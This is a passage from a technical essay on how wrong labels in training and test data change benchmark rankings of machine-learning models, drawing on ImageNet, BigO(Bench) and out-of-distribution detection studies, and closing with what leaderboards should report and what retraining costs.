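The ImageNet figures concern the labels used to score models, and errors there cause a different problem. They leave the trained model as it is and change only its measured accuracy. Let η here be the share of wrong *test* labels. On the mislabelled test examples, let b be the share where the model predicts the wrong recorded label, and c the share where it predicts the true one. Then

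measured accuracy = true accuracy + η(b − c).

If the errors are random, b is low for every good model and c is close to the model's true accuracy. All the scores fall and the gaps between them shrink a little, but the order stays the same, apart from chance differences between models with similar scores. For two classes, this is the formula of Cannings and colleagues.

The ranking can change if some models reproduce the label errors more than others. Suppose 6% of a test set's labels are wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 80% predicts the true label for 60% of the mislabelled examples and the recorded label for 20%, so its measured accuracy is 77.6%. A second model has a true accuracy of 78% but has learned to reproduce more of the annotators' errors. It predicts the true label for 30% of the mislabelled examples and the recorded label for 50%, so its measured accuracy is 79.2% and it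 ranks higher.

Northcutt and colleagues found this pattern among 34 ImageNet models. On the mislabelled images alone, the large NASNet ranked first by the recorded labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. The likely reason is that the training labels contain the same kinds of error as the test labels, and larger models learn them more closely. Northcutt and colleagues didn't test this explanation against others, such as developers choosing designs by their score on the uncorrected test set. The correction process may also have contributed, because the alternative labels that the workers judged came from a ResNet-50. That could favour similar networks over NASNet, but it wouldn't explain why ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50.

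Correcting the labels in the full ImageNet test set left the ranking essentially unchanged because mislabelled images were too rare to affect it. Northcutt and colleagues calculated how the ranking would change if correctly labelled images were gradually removed. Once originally mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test set, up from 2.9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, the small VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after the share of originally mislabelled images rose by about 5 percentage points.

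That 9% refers to the test set, not the training data. Nobody retrained the models, so the calculation doesn't show that ResNet-18 would do better when trained on data with 9% wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues do suggest smaller models for noisy datasets, but that advice goes beyond their experiment, and the fine-tuning results of Jiang and colleagues suggest the opposite. The calculation is a good reason to check the test labels before trusting a comparison between a large and a small model.

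BigO(Bench) is an example of the harmless case. Its labels come from a program that runs each solution on growing inputs and fits a curve to the time and memory used. These labels match human judgement for 84% of time labels and 82% of memory labels. To test whether an error rate of about 16% could change the ranking of models, Chambon and colleagues corrupted up to 15% of the labels in the prediction task, changing them to a random complexity class, a slower-growing one or a faster-growing one. For predicted running times, every model's score fell by 11% to 14% of its value, and at most 2 of 45 pairs of models swapped places.

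The one exception came when the corruption moved memory labels to a slower-growing class, and 9 of the 66 pairs of models swapped places. Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5%, while every other model's fell, by up to 7%. Almost 60% of Llama 4 Scout's mistakes had already been one class too low, so many of them matched the corrupted labels and were marked correct. This made its b in the formula unusually high. In all the other tests, including those where the models wrote programs themselves, no more than 3 of the 66 pairs swapped.

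The models were not trained on the program's labels, so they could not have learned its mistakes from them. Every model was also scored against the same wrong labels. When Chambon and colleagues drew a separate set of errors for each model, the uncertainty in the gap between two models was 1.8 to 3.0 times as large. Gaps below 16 points can therefore be meaningful even with a 16% error rate. But none of this is evidence about how the 14 models would have performed if they had been trained on worse data.

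### A benchmark run again with noisy training labels

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did retrain their models. They studied methods for detecting images that belong to none of the classes a classifier was trained to recognise, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Detecting such images differs from OOD accuracy, where the classes stay the same and the classifier still has to pick the right one.

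One study tested 20 methods for detecting unfamiliar images, all of which can be added to a finished classifier. It trained three kinds of network on 22 sets of labels: four clean, six with real errors and twelve with artificial errors at matching rates. With three random seeds and two saved versions from each run, this gave 396 classifiers. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing gets 50%.

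With just 9% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the median score across all methods and classifiers fell by more than 5 points. Much of the trouble comes from familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The overall score is an average over familiar images, so if a is the classifier's accuracy,

score = a × (score on correctly classified images) + (1 − a) × (score on misclassified images).

The simplest detector treats low classifier confidence as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. On misclassified images, it scored around 50% however accurate the classifier was. If it scored 93% on correctly classified images, its overall score would be 91% with a 95% accurate classifier. If label noise cut the classifier's accuracy to 70%, the overall score would fall to 80%, even though the detector's score on each type of image had not changed. The four methods that performed best on misclassified images compare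 the classifier's internal features for an image with those for the training images, and rely less on the classifier's confidence.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues publish each method's best score for every set of labels, which makes it possible to compare rankings. These are the rank correlations between the 20 methods' order with clean CIFAR-10 labels and their order with noisy ones:

| Noise rate | Human errors | Random flips |
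|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 17% | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The clean ranking is informative at the top, where the four best methods with clean labels were also the four best with 40% human errors. It is much less reliable lower down. MDSEnsemble fell from 6th place to 16th at 9% human errors, while SHE rose from 17th to 6th. But MDSEnsemble came first on Clothing1M with both clean and noisy labels, so its fall on CIFAR-10 didn't reflect a general weakness.

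The figure of 0.94 is somewhat doubtful, since random flips at 9% and 17% changed the order more than flips at 40% did. Each score is the best test result from 18 classifiers, so luck could have a large effect on it. Reporting only the best result also leaves out failures. MDSEnsemble and GRAM, two of the strongest methods with a ResNet-18, often did worse than guessing with the other two kinds of network.

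Human errors and random flips at the same rate can evidently produce different rankings, even though classification accuracy didn't differ noticeably between them in these experiments. The effect would not have shown up in a benchmark that reported only accuracy.

### What a ranking would have to publish

To support claims about noisy training data, a ranking would need to be based on accuracy at several noise rates, including low ones. Most curated datasets have noise rates between 0% and 10%, and measurements at those two rates were not enough to find where the accuracies of Mixup and GroupDRO cross. The ranking would also need to cover more than one kind of error, ideally real human errors as well as random label flips.

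Repeated runs matter just as much. MillionTrees' *submission guidelines*, for a benchmark on finding trees in aerial images, require results from at least three random seeds. GOOD's *Leaderboard*, for graph data, reports ten runs with standard deviations. On one of its tests with molecules, Mixup leads GroupDRO by 2.5 points. That lead is about 2.3 standard errors with ten runs, but it would be only 1.3 with three runs and the same spread, too little to separate the two methods. For noisy labels, each run should also use a fresh set of label flips, because some sets hit more important examples than others.

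The ranking should show which validation data each entrant used and whether the labels were clean. MillionTrees bans any use of the test set for training or selection, but this rule still allows a clean validation set. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used clean validation labels to decide when to stop training. But when they set up the detectors, several worked better with statistics from the large, noisy training set than from the small, clean validation set, even when more than 30% of the training labels were wrong.

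Targeted harm needs a separate test, because a model with a backdoor can still be accurate on ordinary inputs. The organisers could plant a fixed number of poisoned examples in the training data and publish how often the trigger works.

### The cost of retraining

The main objection to this is the amount of computation it requires. DomainBed's default search takes 60 training runs for one method on one test set, or 300 for five methods. Testing clean labels plus two kinds of error at two rates makes five conditions, which brings the total to 1,500 runs. If each of four domains takes a turn as the test set, the total is 6,000. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues could test 20 methods with 198 training runs only because all the detectors could share the same classifiers. For large language models, repeating the pretraining is infeasible for almost everyone. Chambon and colleagues used about 12,000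 GPU hours without pretraining anything.

Cheaper tests exist, but each leaves something out:

- Training only a linear classifier on frozen features costs very little. It also removes most of the damage from random flips, so it can make methods look more tolerant than they would be if the whole network were trained.
- Small networks are cheap to retrain, but the noise rate that hurts a small network most may not be the one that hurts a large one most.
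- Random flips can be added to any dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend them as a test of the worst case, since most detectors coped better with real errors. But by the best scores on Clothing1M, 15 of the 20 did worse with real errors than with random flips at the same rate.
- Corrupting the test labels, as Chambon and colleagues did, needs no retraining at all, but it only tests whether the scoring is reliable.

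Someone choosing between two methods can avoid most of these problems by training both on their own noisy data and comparing them on a small test set with carefully checked labels. They don't need to know the noise rate or find a crossing point. If exactly one of the two methods is right on 15% of the test examples, the accuracy gap can be measured with 1,000 checked examples to a standard error of about 1.2 points, which is small enough to notice a 3-point difference. That standard error doesn't include the variation between training runs.

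The checked examples should be a random sample. Checking only the labels that a model flags as doubtful finds more errors per hour (2.6 times as many per image, by the experts' count for ImageNet), but it creates a test set enriched in label errors, like the one in which ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50. Each rare group needs its own random sample. With 100 checked photographs of waterbirds on land, the standard error for that group would be almost 4 points, which is more than Mixup's lead over GroupDRO on clean labels.
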